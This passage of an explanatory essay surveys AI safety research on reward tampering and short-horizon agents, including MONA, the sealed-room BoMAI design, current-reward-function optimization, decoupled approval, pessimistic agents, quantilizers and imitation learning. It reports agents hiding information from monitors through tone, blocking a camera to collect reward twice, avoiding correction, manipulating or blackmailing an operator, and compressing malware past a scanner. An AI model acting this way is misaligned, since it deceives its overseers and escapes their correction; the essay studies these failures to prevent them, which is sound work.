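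In the second experiment, the model had to remove the applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to pass the information to itself through the tone of its summary, without mentioning nationality. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary model's performance collapsed, while the MONA model's stayed the same, close to the best possible without using nationality.

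The third setting is the closest to the 2022 argument. An agent on a small grid earns 1 for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step it takes. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a block going in. The agent can collect the reward twice by blocking the camera with one block, then getting both blocks into the hole. Suppose, for illustration, that the intended route took 5 steps and the route that blocks the camera took 15. The intended route would earn 0.95 and the other 1.85, but only an agent that looked far enough ahead would see the advantage. In the experiments, agents with a long horizon blocked the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one block and stopped.

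These results show that shortening the horizon can remove an incentive to tamper with a sensor, at least in a small world. But the agent in the third setting had a lot of help, because its approval came from the scores of a policy that already behaved as the researchers wanted, so the overseer in effect knew the right plan in advance. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though even with a lot of noise it succeeded at some horizon without blocking the camera. The two language-model settings had only two steps, and in the programming one the researchers prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

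The overseer also has to judge an action before she sees how it turns out. In a variation of the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model to give approval, and that copy made the loan decision from the summary. The hidden signals came back because the model learned to write summaries that steered the frozen copy. If the overseer waited a year to see how satisfied she was before approving tonight's work, she would be rewarding whatever had produced that satisfaction, including tampering she had failed to notice.

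MONA does not prevent gaming within a single step. The agent still has an incentive to send the woman one false report about the reservoir tonight if the report would win her approval. Developers therefore have to keep each step too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage, and Farquhar and colleagues say that the right size for a strongly superhuman system is uncertain. They also say that the method removes only the incentive that training creates. A model that has acquired long-term aims in some other way may still act on them.

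Farquhar and colleagues also consider longer cut-offs. As before, they contrast a firm cut-off, beyond which rewards have no influence, with discounting, under which a reward's influence fades smoothly. But they note that with any cut-off longer than one step, distant rewards can still affect the agent's present choice indirectly. An agent that looks ten steps ahead has to predict what it will do at the tenth step, and that choice will depend on rewards further off still. They find this effect hard to predict but think it is probably milder than the ordinary incentive.

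### How a short horizon can fail

Cohen gave Hear This Idea the example of an agent that maximizes its reward over the next hour but could break the clock, so that the signal ending the hour never arrives. To judge whether the horizon is safe, people would then have to estimate how long it takes to break a clock, not how long it takes to conquer the world. Suppose the agent acts once a minute, earns 0.8 each time, and would lose 0.1 a minute during 50 minutes of work on the clock. It gives up 5 units in all and recovers them within seven minutes of extra time. The end of the hour reaches the agent through a physical channel, as its reward does, and the agent can interfere with either. (An agent that looks only at its next reward has no clock to break.)

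A short horizon can also fail even if nobody tampers with it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had simple learners play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against their own previous move. Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. A learner with γ = 0 should always defect, and under ordinary training nearly all of them did.

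The researchers then added an outer loop, a second layer of training that ran many learners side by side and at intervals replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Large groups of learners then often cooperated with their future selves, although each learner still adjusted its behavior only for immediate reward. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 a step and one that always defects earns −0.5, so the cooperators scored higher whenever the outer loop compared them.

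Q-learning, a common method, sometimes failed the same test even without an outer loop. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of the reward that each action brings. Because it mostly repeats its last move, cooperation usually follows cooperation and defection usually follows defection. This makes its estimate for cooperation too high for an agent that maximizes only the current step's reward. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

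Krueger and colleagues proposed moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to another. This brought cooperation down to nearly the ordinary level in the simple tests, although it still reached 20% in some small groups. The method didn't work in their simulation of a news recommender, where the outer loop had made the system more accurate but also changed users' interests faster.

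Suppose the council ran a copy of its agent in each of twenty districts and each month replaced the worst with copies of the best. The survivors could be the copies whose earlier actions had made residents easier to please, even if no copy cared about the next month. Developers do something similar when they compare versions of a model and build on the most successful. But the learners in these experiments were tiny, and this kind of selection can favor only behavior that has already succeeded. It seems more likely to produce gradual influence over people than a takeover that no copy has tried.

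Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) separates two meanings of "episode": the stretch of activity that people would naturally call an episode, such as a game or a conversation, and the stretch over which training pushes the model to care about consequences. For Krueger's learners, the natural episode was a single step, but training pushed them to care about consequences over a longer period. Developers who assume that the two are the same could believe that they have a myopic agent when they have trained one that cares about later consequences.

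Even if the two match, the model may come to care about things beyond the episode. Suppose training on one-evening shifts gives the agent a liking for well-run buses. Nothing limits that liking to tonight's buses, and training will correct it only if the agent gives up some of tonight's reward to improve tomorrow's service.

Mallen expects a system with both short-term and long-term aims to shift towards the long-term ones as it reflects on them. An interest in present reward gives the system little reason to preserve that interest, while even a weak long-term aim gives it some reason to preserve the aim. He also thinks a weak long-term aim could be enough for a system to undermine its developers early on, if it found an opportunity that took almost no reward away from the present task. Its interest in present reward would give it little reason to hold back, since getting caught much later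 wouldn't affect that reward.

### Rewards promised from far away

An agent that cares only about the reward for its current action can still be influenced by what it expects to happen years later. Suppose the agent in the town cares only about the score for tonight's work, but doesn't care when that score is recorded. If a more capable AI later took over the town's records, it could change tonight's score to 1 for every agent that had helped it. Mallen raises this possibility in notes to his essay and calls it speculative. He points out that changing the scores would take very little effort for an AI that had already taken over, so an agent might expect the reward even if no one had promised it. For AIs that monitor other AIs, he suggests that developers might, as a precaution, not keep the records needed to reward them this way.

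The same idea weakens a proposal that builds on MONA. Mallen suggests that developers could use the method to produce a system that cares only about the return on its present action, then set the approval to zero or nearly zero for real tasks. Such a system would be as useful in ordinary work as one that cared about the whole episode, and it would find a takeover much harder. But once its actions gained control of the reward, the system could use that control to reward the earlier actions that had helped. Mallen is not much reassured by the difficulty of arranging this.

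Experiments have not settled whether current models respond to distant incentives, because the tests by Højmark and colleagues can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it for a later purpose. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), the researchers at Apollo Research say that current reward-seeking is probably of the first kind. To tell the two apart, they propose changing what a model believes about the grader's power over its long-term goals. A model that wanted only the grader's approval should behave the same whatever it believes about that power.

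### The pull towards longer tasks

Developers have strong reasons to build systems that work for longer on their own. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, about 11.3 hours by METR's usual count, measures the length of tasks it can complete, not how far ahead it cares about reward. But Mallen notes that language model developers usually give a single reward at the end of an episode, so training on longer tasks produces longer episodes unless developers divide up the reward.

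An agent trained with MONA will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than an ordinary one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that such an agent could have found AlphaGo's "Move 37," a move in a 2016 match that top Go players first took for a blunder, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. They argue that MONA agents could still be better than people, since it is easier to judge a plan than to invent one. In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) and David Lindner, one of the inventors of MONA, discuss whether it could lead to AI smarter than people. MONA's inventors advise against using it on current systems and recommend better monitoring instead.

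How much a company gives up by using a short-sighted agent depends on how well its reward measures what it wants. In the programming experiment, the short-sighted model wrote better code, so a company selling code would have had a commercial reason to prefer it. Companies would be much more tempted to use a long horizon with a reward like profit, which they want and can measure fairly well. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent trained for profit that discovers it can make money by emailing people ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A scanner that checks outgoing code would probably catch the ransomware at first. If the developers then used ordinary training against the scanner, the agent might learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner missed it.

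## Sealing the agent and its operator in a room for each episode

In 2020, Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter published a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with the person who rewards it, and it tries to maximize only the reward that arrives before the door opens. Opening the door ends the episode. If the episode ended after an hour instead, the agent could gain by breaking the clock.

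The idea of an AI that only answers questions predates BoMAI. Cohen and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who wrote about an "Oracle AI" in 2012. BoMAI adds a full algorithm and proofs about it, which *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) presents at greater length.

The design is meant to make Assumption 5 fail. If no information could leave the room, there would be a theoretical argument that a takeover is impossible, at least until the episode ends.

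### The room and the door

At each step the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. The computer has no connection to the outside. The operator is there because some tasks, such as proposing a research plan, need a person to judge them. Cohen and colleagues don't regard her presence as a safety measure, and an automatic scorer could replace her for simpler tasks.

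When the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer first ends the episode by filling every remaining step with a blank observation and a reward of 0. Episodes also end if they reach a time limit. The next episode starts only when an operator returns and begins it, and the door then locks again.

Suppose the woman in the town spends a 100-step episode with the agent and rewards it 0.7 per step. At step 40 the agent could persuade her to leave and seize the power station. It would lose the remaining 60 × 0.7 = 42 units of reward as soon as she opened the door, and it would gain nothing even if she succeeded, since its plans give no weight to later episodes.

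Cohen and colleagues draw this as a causal diagram, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. Within an episode, the agent's actions affect the state of the room, which affects the rewards. The room and the outside world can affect each other only between episodes. No path leads from an action out into the world and back to a reward the agent is working for, so the agent has nothing to gain from changing the outside world. They call such an agent "unambitious," although it may still seek power over whatever is in the room, including the operator.

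### Choosing actions and asking a mentor

At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the single world-model that its whole history makes most probable. It then follows the policy π with the highest value of

V(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₘ₋₁]

where m is the number of steps in the episode and E is the average that the chosen model predicts. The sum stops at the last step, which makes this a firm cut-off.

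In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the actions instead. The probability of this in episode i is

pᵢ = min{1, η · IGᵢ}

Here IGᵢ is the expected information gain, or how much the agent expects a mentored episode to change its beliefs about the world and the mentor's policy. The designers choose the constant η. With η = 2, an expected gain of 0.3 gives a 60% chance of calling the mentor, and a gain of 0.01 gives 2%.

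When Cohen posted a draft online for criticism in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), readers asked why the agent couldn't explore by itself. He answered that the clever exploration rules he had considered make an agent insatiably curious, so it "has to try killing everyone just to check" whether that is a cheat code. The human mentor who explores in its place tries only what a person would try.

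### What the theorems promise

The results about ability assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are both among the hypotheses the agent starts with. The first theorem limits how often the agent needs its mentor:

E[p₀² + p₁² + p₂² + …] < ∞

The agent's initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and it calls the mentor often only while it expects to learn a lot. Calling the mentor with probability 1/i in episode i would satisfy the theorem, and the mentor would then lead about 14 of the first million episodes. A probability of 1/√i would not satisfy it, because the squares of the probabilities would have an infinite sum.

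The second says that BoMAI ends up earning at least as much as the mentor would:

lim inf (Vᵢ(BoMAI) − Vᵢ(mentor)) ≥ 0, with probability 1

Both values are true expected rewards in episode i, and the formula means that any shortfall of the agent relative to the mentor eventually shrinks below any given margin. The proof first shows that the agent's predictions become accurate both for its own plans and for the mentor's behavior. The agent always takes the plan its model scores highest, so it can't keep doing noticeably worse than the mentor, because its model would then score the mentor's behavior higher.

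Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than any person, because they doubt that people learn more than a fraction of what they could from their observations. This expectation is speculative, and the theorem doesn't give a time by which the agent will match human performance.

### When the agent's model is wrong about the room

The causal diagram describes the real room, but the agent acts on a model it has learned, and locking the door doesn't rule out the proximal model. An agent that took its reward to be the number in the computer's memory could still aim to have someone change that number after the door opened. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't guarantee a well-behaved agent.

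Their remedy is the penalty on memory described earlier, which relies on the kind of program they allow as a world-model. Each program is a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes, with two working tapes, one limited in length and the other endless. During an episode the machine can use only the limited tape. Between episodes it can use the endless one, but it cannot output rewards.

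A model can therefore update the outside world between episodes without penalty and treat it as frozen during each episode. If a model's reward depends on the outside effects of actions taken in the same episode, the model has to compute those effects before it outputs the reward. This uses more cells on the limited tape, which lowers the model's prior weight. A machine could avoid the penalty by storing information in its internal states instead of on the tape, so the 2021 version counts each doubling of the number of states as one more cell.

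Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the reward it predicts never depends on outside events that the current episode's actions caused. They prove that a severe enough penalty will probably leave the agent using only benign models. The proof assumes that accurate models that are not benign need more memory than the true model, which they call the Space Requirements Assumption.

The theorem leaves open when the agent reaches that point, and any penalty someone actually sets leaves some chance of failure. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the early period should be safe too. The agent would soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, long before it knew enough about the unseen outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible for an agent that starts out knowing nothing, but a system first trained on human writing would know about power stations and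 bribery before its first episode, and so before it learned that opening the door ends its reward.

### The evidence about memory

Cohen and colleagues offer leaderboard data from ten simulated environments as evidence for this assumption. For each environment, they took the neural network that used the least memory among those with above-median scores. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and environment size by how many numbers describe the environment's state.

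| Numbers describing the environment's state | Width of the smallest good network |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 6 | 64 |
| 8 | 64 and 128 |
| 11 | 64 and 110 |
| 24 | 400 and 1,600 |

The trend is clear, but the evidence is weak. These networks choose actions and need not model their environments, and their widths depend partly on their programmers' choices. The widths also differ fourfold between two environments of the same size, 24. The assumption depends on a narrower claim, that modeling a room together with the world around it takes more memory than modeling the room alone. Cohen and colleagues suggest testing this next, having found no data on it.

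David Krueger pointed to a way around the earlier version of this assumption, which concerned computing time, and won one of the small cash prizes Cohen offered for objections. To predict the operator, a model has to predict her thoughts, including her thoughts about what will happen after she leaves. The model may therefore already be simulating part of the outside future, and could reuse that work. Cohen replied that she won't think through everything that matters outside the room, so some extra computation remains. That may be true, but the extra amount is smaller than the picture of a frozen world suggests, and the objection seems to apply to memory as well.

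Wei Dai won the largest prize, $120, for objecting that a short program that predicts the room well might do so by simulating a whole universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings could work out that their predictions are guiding an agent somewhere else, predict accurately until it trusts them, and then mislead it. Cohen answered that simulating the beings takes unnecessary computation, so a penalty on computation should favor a program that simply predicts. But Paul Christiano pointed out that the penalty in the draft would hardly affect the agent until extremely late in its life. Cohen then put the chance that such programs would dominate at about one in five, called that very high, and changed the prior. The published version penalizes memory and assumes that such programs need more of it than the true model does.

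If the penalty is too harsh, the agent settles for crude models and is useless, but if it is too mild, the theorem offers little protection. For the draft, Cohen suggested starting with a harsh penalty and relaxing it until the agent reached human level. Dai objected that nobody would know where the unsafe region began, so relaxing the penalty might lead into it before the agent became useful.

### What the agent could do to the operator

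The locked door protects the people outside, but Dai pointed out that the agent would manipulate the operator into giving maximum reward if it could, and Cohen agreed. Dai thought that if the conversations were long enough, there was a more than 90% chance that the agent's best strategy would be hypnosis or something like it. He worried most that the agent would persuade the operator of a worldview that made her feel she should be generous to the agent. She might then go home and spread that worldview.

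Cohen answered that the agent would gain from the operator's devotion but not from anything it led her to do outside, so nothing would push those effects towards disaster. He compared the risk to that of the first nuclear reaction, which created unprecedented temperatures and gave people good reason to ask whether the atmosphere would catch fire. If an operator came out hypnotized, the designers could change the arrangement and try again, for instance by adding a second operator who watches the first and can only end the episode.

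Dai replied that repeated repairs make the agent more likely to eventually find a catastrophic form of manipulation. If one form in a hundred is catastrophic, a team that stops after its first failure runs a 1% risk of catastrophe, while a team that patches and retries 50 times runs a risk of about 39%. Cohen could reasonably dispute the one-in-a-hundred figure, but his case for tinkering depends on the true figure being very small.

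The 2020 paper also considers blackmail, in which the agent could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it full reward. The agent would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. Cohen and colleagues think the threat would not be credible, because the agent can act outside only through the operator, and she can defeat it by doing nothing once she leaves. This defense works if she knows she has been threatened, but it helps less against a plan of the agent's that she believes is her own.

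Another commenter thought the operator's weakness made the design safe. The commenter argued that an agent that can easily talk her into giving it full reward will never attempt anything harder, as in Joscha Bach's joke, so an incorruptible operator would make escape the easier route. Cohen disagreed. He thought the design was safe because the agent has nothing to gain outside, which is true only if the room is secure.

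### Answers that only look good

Even an honest operator can reward only what she understands. Christiano mainly objected that the design delivers "answers that look good to a human," which may not be good answers. Dai gave a case where ending the episode when the operator leaves the room makes this worse. If she describes her symptoms and asks whether she needs emergency treatment, the right answer may be yes. But if the agent says yes, she will leave for the hospital and it will lose the rest of its reward, so it says no. Letting her enter one reward for the whole episode before leaving would remove that incentive, and Cohen accepted the change.

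For harder questions, Cohen would send in a cancer researcher to ask for a research proposal, let her test it outside, and send her back with what she learned. In the next episode she could also ask for the best argument that the proposal will fail. Dai observed that every such argument is optimized to sound good, so the researcher would need a counterargument to it, and then another to that. She would in effect be searching an enormous tree of arguments by hand.

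Cohen and colleagues offer two variants in response. The first puts two debating agents in the room with the operator. Both lose if the door opens early, so neither could win by tricking her into starting a takeover.

The second variant drops reward. At the end of an episode, the operator reads a description of an event and types her probability that it will happen. The agent maximizes the expected logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If its explanations move her from 0.5 to 0.9 and the event happens, its score rises from −0.69 to −0.11. If the event doesn't happen, its score falls from −0.69 to −2.30, so misleading her lowers its expected score. The agent predicts the recorded outcomes as if its actions couldn't affect them, so it has no reason to rig the record. Cohen and colleagues concede that without the room, this agent would want to replace the operator with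 something better at prediction.

### Leaks, computing power and rivals

Cohen and colleagues designed a room that they say a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box inside a near-vacuum, surrounded by a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. She types by interrupting laser beams and cannot touch the computer. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues rate her job as much safer than a coal miner's. The hardest leak to stop is vibration through the glass box's supports, and they only sketch a solution.

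One commenter would not trust any such box to hold a superintelligent AI, because the AI might know physics that people don't. Cohen replied that a proof that depends on an assumption about physics can still be useful if the assumption is very likely true. Persuading the operator was enough to win in Yudkowsky's experiment, but here the agent's reward stops when a persuaded operator opens the door.

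Nobody can run BoMAI as written. The theorems require it to consider a model of the whole world among countless others, and it plans by comparing every possible sequence of actions. Just two choices at each of 40 steps would give about a trillion sequences, and BoMAI's actual choices are whole passages of text. A commenter doubted that the result would be smarter than a trillion people working on the same problem. Cohen expects approximations to replace the exhaustive search, as they did in game-playing programs, and grants that researchers would have to check whether each one breaks the safety result. Little of the proof would apply to a trained neural network, which has no explicit list of models and no prior that counts memory cells, though the locked room and the short episode would carry over more easily.

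Competition may be the most practical difficulty. A sealed agent could draft the town's bus timetable, but it could not watch the buses and reroute them during a flood. Christiano said that if he relied on such a system while other people had "more liberal AI advisors," he would quickly be left behind. Another commenter expected owners to switch off the safety measures and use the system in the open. Cohen thought owners would keep the measures if they believed that removing them would wipe out humanity. He added that running BoMAI at least gives nobody a new reason to try something more dangerous. He thought dealing with a race between developers would require treaties as well as technical designs, and he offered only a design.

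## Agent designs meant to remove the motive

Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that the most promising way to find new safety ideas is to design idealized agents that break one or more of his six assumptions. A short planning horizon puts Assumption 4 in doubt, keeping the agent in a sealed room targets Assumption 5, and an agent that no longer sees its reward cannot run the test. Other designs let the agent plan far ahead in the open world and try to remove its reason for tampering with its reward.

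### Drawing an agent's incentives

Everitt and colleagues analyze several such designs with causal influence diagrams, which Cohen and colleagues also used for the sealed room. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. As in the room, an agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Even then it may have no such reason, because the effect along the chain could be zero.

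In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) describe a program that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. To isolate the effect of opinions, they ask how often the user would click on an ordinary post if a different post had already changed her mind. If she clicks on it 30% of the time now but would click 40% of the time after seeing something polarizing, the program could gain ten percentage points through her opinions alone, so it has a reason to change them.

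### Judging the future by today's reward function

Everitt and colleagues distinguish between tampering with the reward function, which is the program that computes the reward, and tampering with its inputs. If a program in the town computed the evening score from water sensors and bus records, an agent could tamper with the function by rewriting the program, or with its inputs by taping over a sensor.

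One proposed remedy for an agent rewriting its reward function is current-reward-function optimization, which its proponents trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can change their own code. The agent predicts what each plan would lead to, then scores the predicted outcomes with its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function.

Their running example is a small grid where the agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The reward is

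θ_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants only diamonds, so θ_d should be 1 and θ_r should be −1. But the agent can step on a tile that switches θ_r to 1. Suppose it can reach one diamond and two rocks.

| Plan | Reward under the function in force at the end | Reward under today's function |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Switch θ_r to 1, then bring in everything | 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

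An ordinary agent compares 3 with 1 and tampers. An agent that uses today's function compares −1 with 1 and leaves the tile alone.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested this in a similar grid in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. The standard agent quickly learned to tamper and collected more reward, while the agent that judged outcomes by its current reward function didn't tamper and brought in more diamonds. The design requires an agent that can work out what reward its function would give for any imagined outcome. The version they tested learned to predict rocks and diamonds separately and pursued whichever the current function favored. It is hard to see what an agent would have to predict in place of rocks and diamonds for a whole town.

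The same method can make an agent resist correction. Suppose the reward function starts out wrong, with rocks worth 1 and diamonds worth −1, and the user corrects it whenever the agent passes her. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behavior expects to put one diamond in the goal area if it is corrected, which it scores as −1. If it avoids correction, it can put two rocks there, which it scores as 2, so it walks around the user.

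Everitt and colleagues describe another version that plans as if it will always pursue its current reward function. It has no reason to avoid the user, and it collects diamonds once she corrects it. But it has no reason to seek her out or to protect a good function from accidental damage. Their proofs also assume that nobody else reacts to the agent's reward function. If others could read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate.

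Readers on the Alignment Forum complained that people there had discussed the main idea for a decade, and one worried that the field kept re-solving the same problems. Everitt answered that the paper was for reinforcement learning researchers, many of whom find the result surprising, and that it matches each remedy to the problem it solves. Another complaint was that the model separates actions that change the agent's goal from its other actions, although the real world has no such clear division. Everitt replied that these labels only help people analyze the agent, which just needs access to its current reward function.

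That answers the complaint about rewriting the reward function, but the agent could still tamper with the function's inputs. Cohen thinks rewriting is hardly a problem for an agent that plans with a world-model, because an agent that already has its reward function doesn't need to model the function as something that can change. He expects such an agent to build helpers that seize power and supply whatever observations its function scores highest. In the magic box example, putting the paper in front of the camera is this kind of tampering.

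To remove the motive to tamper with inputs, Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea of basing reward on the agent's beliefs. In their example, an agent rewarded for diamonds can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. A function that scores what the camera shows would reward this, but one that scores what the agent believes would not, because the agent knows where the pictures came from. The beliefs are hard to read, however, because networks can store the same belief in different ways. One network might store 90% confidence that a reservoir is sound as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a function written for the first would reward the opposite belief in the second. Cohen objects that the method would work only if designers could write the agent's world-model by hand, which nobody can do for the real world. Everitt and colleagues say only that the beliefs can be read in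 principle.

### Feedback on actions the agent did not take

Uesato and colleagues proposed decoupled approval in 2020. The agent independently picks one action to carry out and another to ask its overseer about, and training reinforces or discourages only the action it asked about. If the action it carried out corrupts the feedback, the corruption raises the score of whatever action it asked about, so training doesn't favor tampering over other actions.

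Suppose an agent chooses between honest work, which its supervisor rates 0.6, and tampering, which she rates 0 but which makes every score come out as 1. Under ordinary training, tampering earns 1 and honest work earns 0.6. Under decoupled approval, the agent asks for a rating of an action chosen independently of the one it carries out. If it carries out each action half the time, asking about tampering earns an average of 0.5 and asking about honest work earns 0.8, so training favors honest work.

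The method fails if the corruption depends on the question. If tampering installed a program that gave 1 to tampering and 0 to honest work, tampering would average 0.5 and honest work 0.3. As with MONA, the overseer must also judge actions without seeing their results. Cohen says that an agent trained on feedback about the long-term value of actions, by this method or others, does whatever a person would find most promising, so it is no more capable than a good imitator of that person. If people instead rated imagined histories of actions and observations, he worries that they would approve of one in which the agent had secretly launched a powerful helper, as long as the observations looked normal. The agent would then learn to judge a world by whether its records look good.

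### Inferring what people want

An agent could also learn its goal by watching people. In inverse reinforcement learning, it assumes that a person's actions serve some goal, infers that goal and then pursues it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended this in 2016 with the assistance game, in which a person and an agent work towards the same goal but only the person knows what it is.

Everitt and colleagues find this design attractive because the agent can't influence the person's goal, so its only reason to affect the evidence about that goal is to make it more informative. They note that it could do this by forcefully interrogating the user. In the grid, an agent that trusts the user goes to her as soon as it can. But an agent with this design may ignore a correction that it judges uninformative. Its designers must also give it a rule that links her behavior to her goal. The usual rule,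 that people act more or less rationally, doesn't describe evidence that the agent has tampered with.

Cohen objects that the agent sees people's actions only through some machine that records them. Suppose the woman closes a valve at the reservoir and the agent reads about it in a log. She may have wanted to stop a leak, or she may have wanted the log to show a person closing a valve. Every recorded action fits both kinds of explanation, and an agent that believed the second would take over the machine to make sure that humanlike actions kept appearing in the log. This could happen even if she has one fixed goal, because the agent could be wrong about what it is.

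This version of the argument is weaker than the one about reward, and Cohen accepts that an agent might find the odd explanation too implausible to consider. People rarely do things for the sake of a log, and a system trained on a lot of human writing would have learned that. Assumption 3 is more likely to fail here, though nobody has shown that it would.

### Pessimists and quantilizers

Cohen and Hutter's 2020 pessimistic agent violates Assumption 2. It keeps a set of world-models that fit its experience reasonably well. Like the agent in *Inverse Reward Design*, it picks the plan whose worst outcome across those models is best. When every plan looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act in its place.

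The table shows, with invented numbers, how this deters the agent from testing the reward channel. The agent gives the distal and proximal models a probability of 0.45 each, and gives 0.1 to a third model in which any interference leads to permanent shutdown.

| Plan | Distal model | Proximal model | Shutdown model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
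| Test the channel, then act on the result | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

Unlike an agent that maximizes expected reward, the pessimistic agent does not run the test. It behaves a little like an agent with a dogmatic prior, but it is cautious about anything unfamiliar, so the designers don't have to think of each danger in advance.

The mentor is important because some plausible model may predict that honest work also ends badly, perhaps because the council will soon replace the agent. Without a mentor, the pessimist would have to choose among bad options, possibly including a takeover. Instead, it hands control to the mentor and discards the models that predicted disaster as it sees that the mentor's actions don't lead to one.

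Cohen says that such an agent, like BoMAI, should eventually earn at least as much as its mentor. He expects it to do better, but he isn't sure how willing it would be to try new strategies. If it considers too few models, it may leave out the one that would have deterred it, and if it considers too many, it will keep calling the mentor. He praised RAMBO, a practical relative by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes. In RAMBO, one neural network learns to earn reward while another, which models the environment, learns to make that reward low without contradicting past data. Cohen thought a much larger version might plausibly be both superhuman and safe. He said at the time that his own attempt at practical pessimism wasn't working.

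Jessica Taylor's quantilizer also breaks Assumption 2. It imitates a person but chooses only from the top fraction of what they might do, such as the top 1%, ranked by expected reward. If the person would take some action with probability p, a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q takes it with probability at most p/q. Suppose an ordinary council worker would disable the alarm on the reward channel on one evening in a trillion. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so on at most one in ten billion.

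This bound depends on knowing what the person would do. An imitator learns from examples, so in a new situation it should give some probability to many actions it can't rule out. Suppose it gives a dangerous action one chance in a million, although no person would ever take it, and the quantilizer keeps the top trillionth. The bound p/q is then a million, which is no limit, since a probability can't exceed 1. Cohen says such an agent is just optimizing. He suggests an imitator that gives probability only to actions it is confident a person would take, and asks for more demonstrations when it isn't confident of any.

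### Imitating people and staying close to them

Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that, ideally, nobody would try any of his designs and everyone would use imitation learning instead. An imitator predicts what a person would do and does that, and Cohen had already excluded such programs from his argument. Cohen and Hutter begin *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* by arguing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a program that did so would be a very bad imitation of one.

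Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which depend on some part of the imitator becoming an agent with its own aims. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction requires choosing what to think about, that those choices must serve a goal, and that controlling the world would help with most goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part making these choices has only ever visibly affected the computation around it, so the simplest model of its choices covers only that computation, as the chess program's model covers only the board.

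The reply seems to conflict with Cohen's defense of Assumption 3. There he expects that an agent that already understands computers would need little more to form the proximal model. Cohen and Hutter partly anticipate this objection. They argue that knowing how a computer works doesn't include knowing how one's own possible choices would enter it, and that adding this link makes the model more complex. A reward-seeking agent in the town already has evidence of its effects on the world, which a hidden part of a predictor lacks. That difference is real, but the conclusion still depends on how much complexity the link adds, which nobody has measured.

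In another argument, adapted from work by Hubinger and colleagues in 2019, a hidden agent imitates people well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its own aims later. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training this agent's only useful job is to approve the output of the part that does the imitating, which is trivial, so training should replace the agent with something simpler. They say their answer isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

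They also address Wei Dai's worry about the sealed room, which is that the best predictor might simulate intelligent beings who mislead it. They argue that a model in which such beings pick out our world and broadcast it is more complex than one that picks out our world directly.

Their case is only about extinction, and a faithful imitation of people would lie and cheat as often as people do. Imitation also gives up most of the prospect of doing better than people. Developers have been unwilling to stop there. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all the leading language models of the time as reinforcement learning agents held close to a "base policy" that only predicts. The penalty for moving away from the base policy is the KL divergence

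Σₐ π(a) · ln(π(a) / b(a))

where π(a) is the probability that the trained agent takes action a, and b(a) is the probability under the base policy.

An agent that always takes an action that the base policy takes with probability p incurs a penalty of ln(1/p). Suppose developers limit the total penalty to 20. If the base policy were the trusted person, and she would tamper only once in 10³⁰ occasions, the penalty for tampering would be 69, which exceeds the limit. But if the base policy is a predictor that can't rule out tampering and assigns it a probability of one in a million, the penalty is only 13.8, which is within the limit. The quantilizer has the same weakness.

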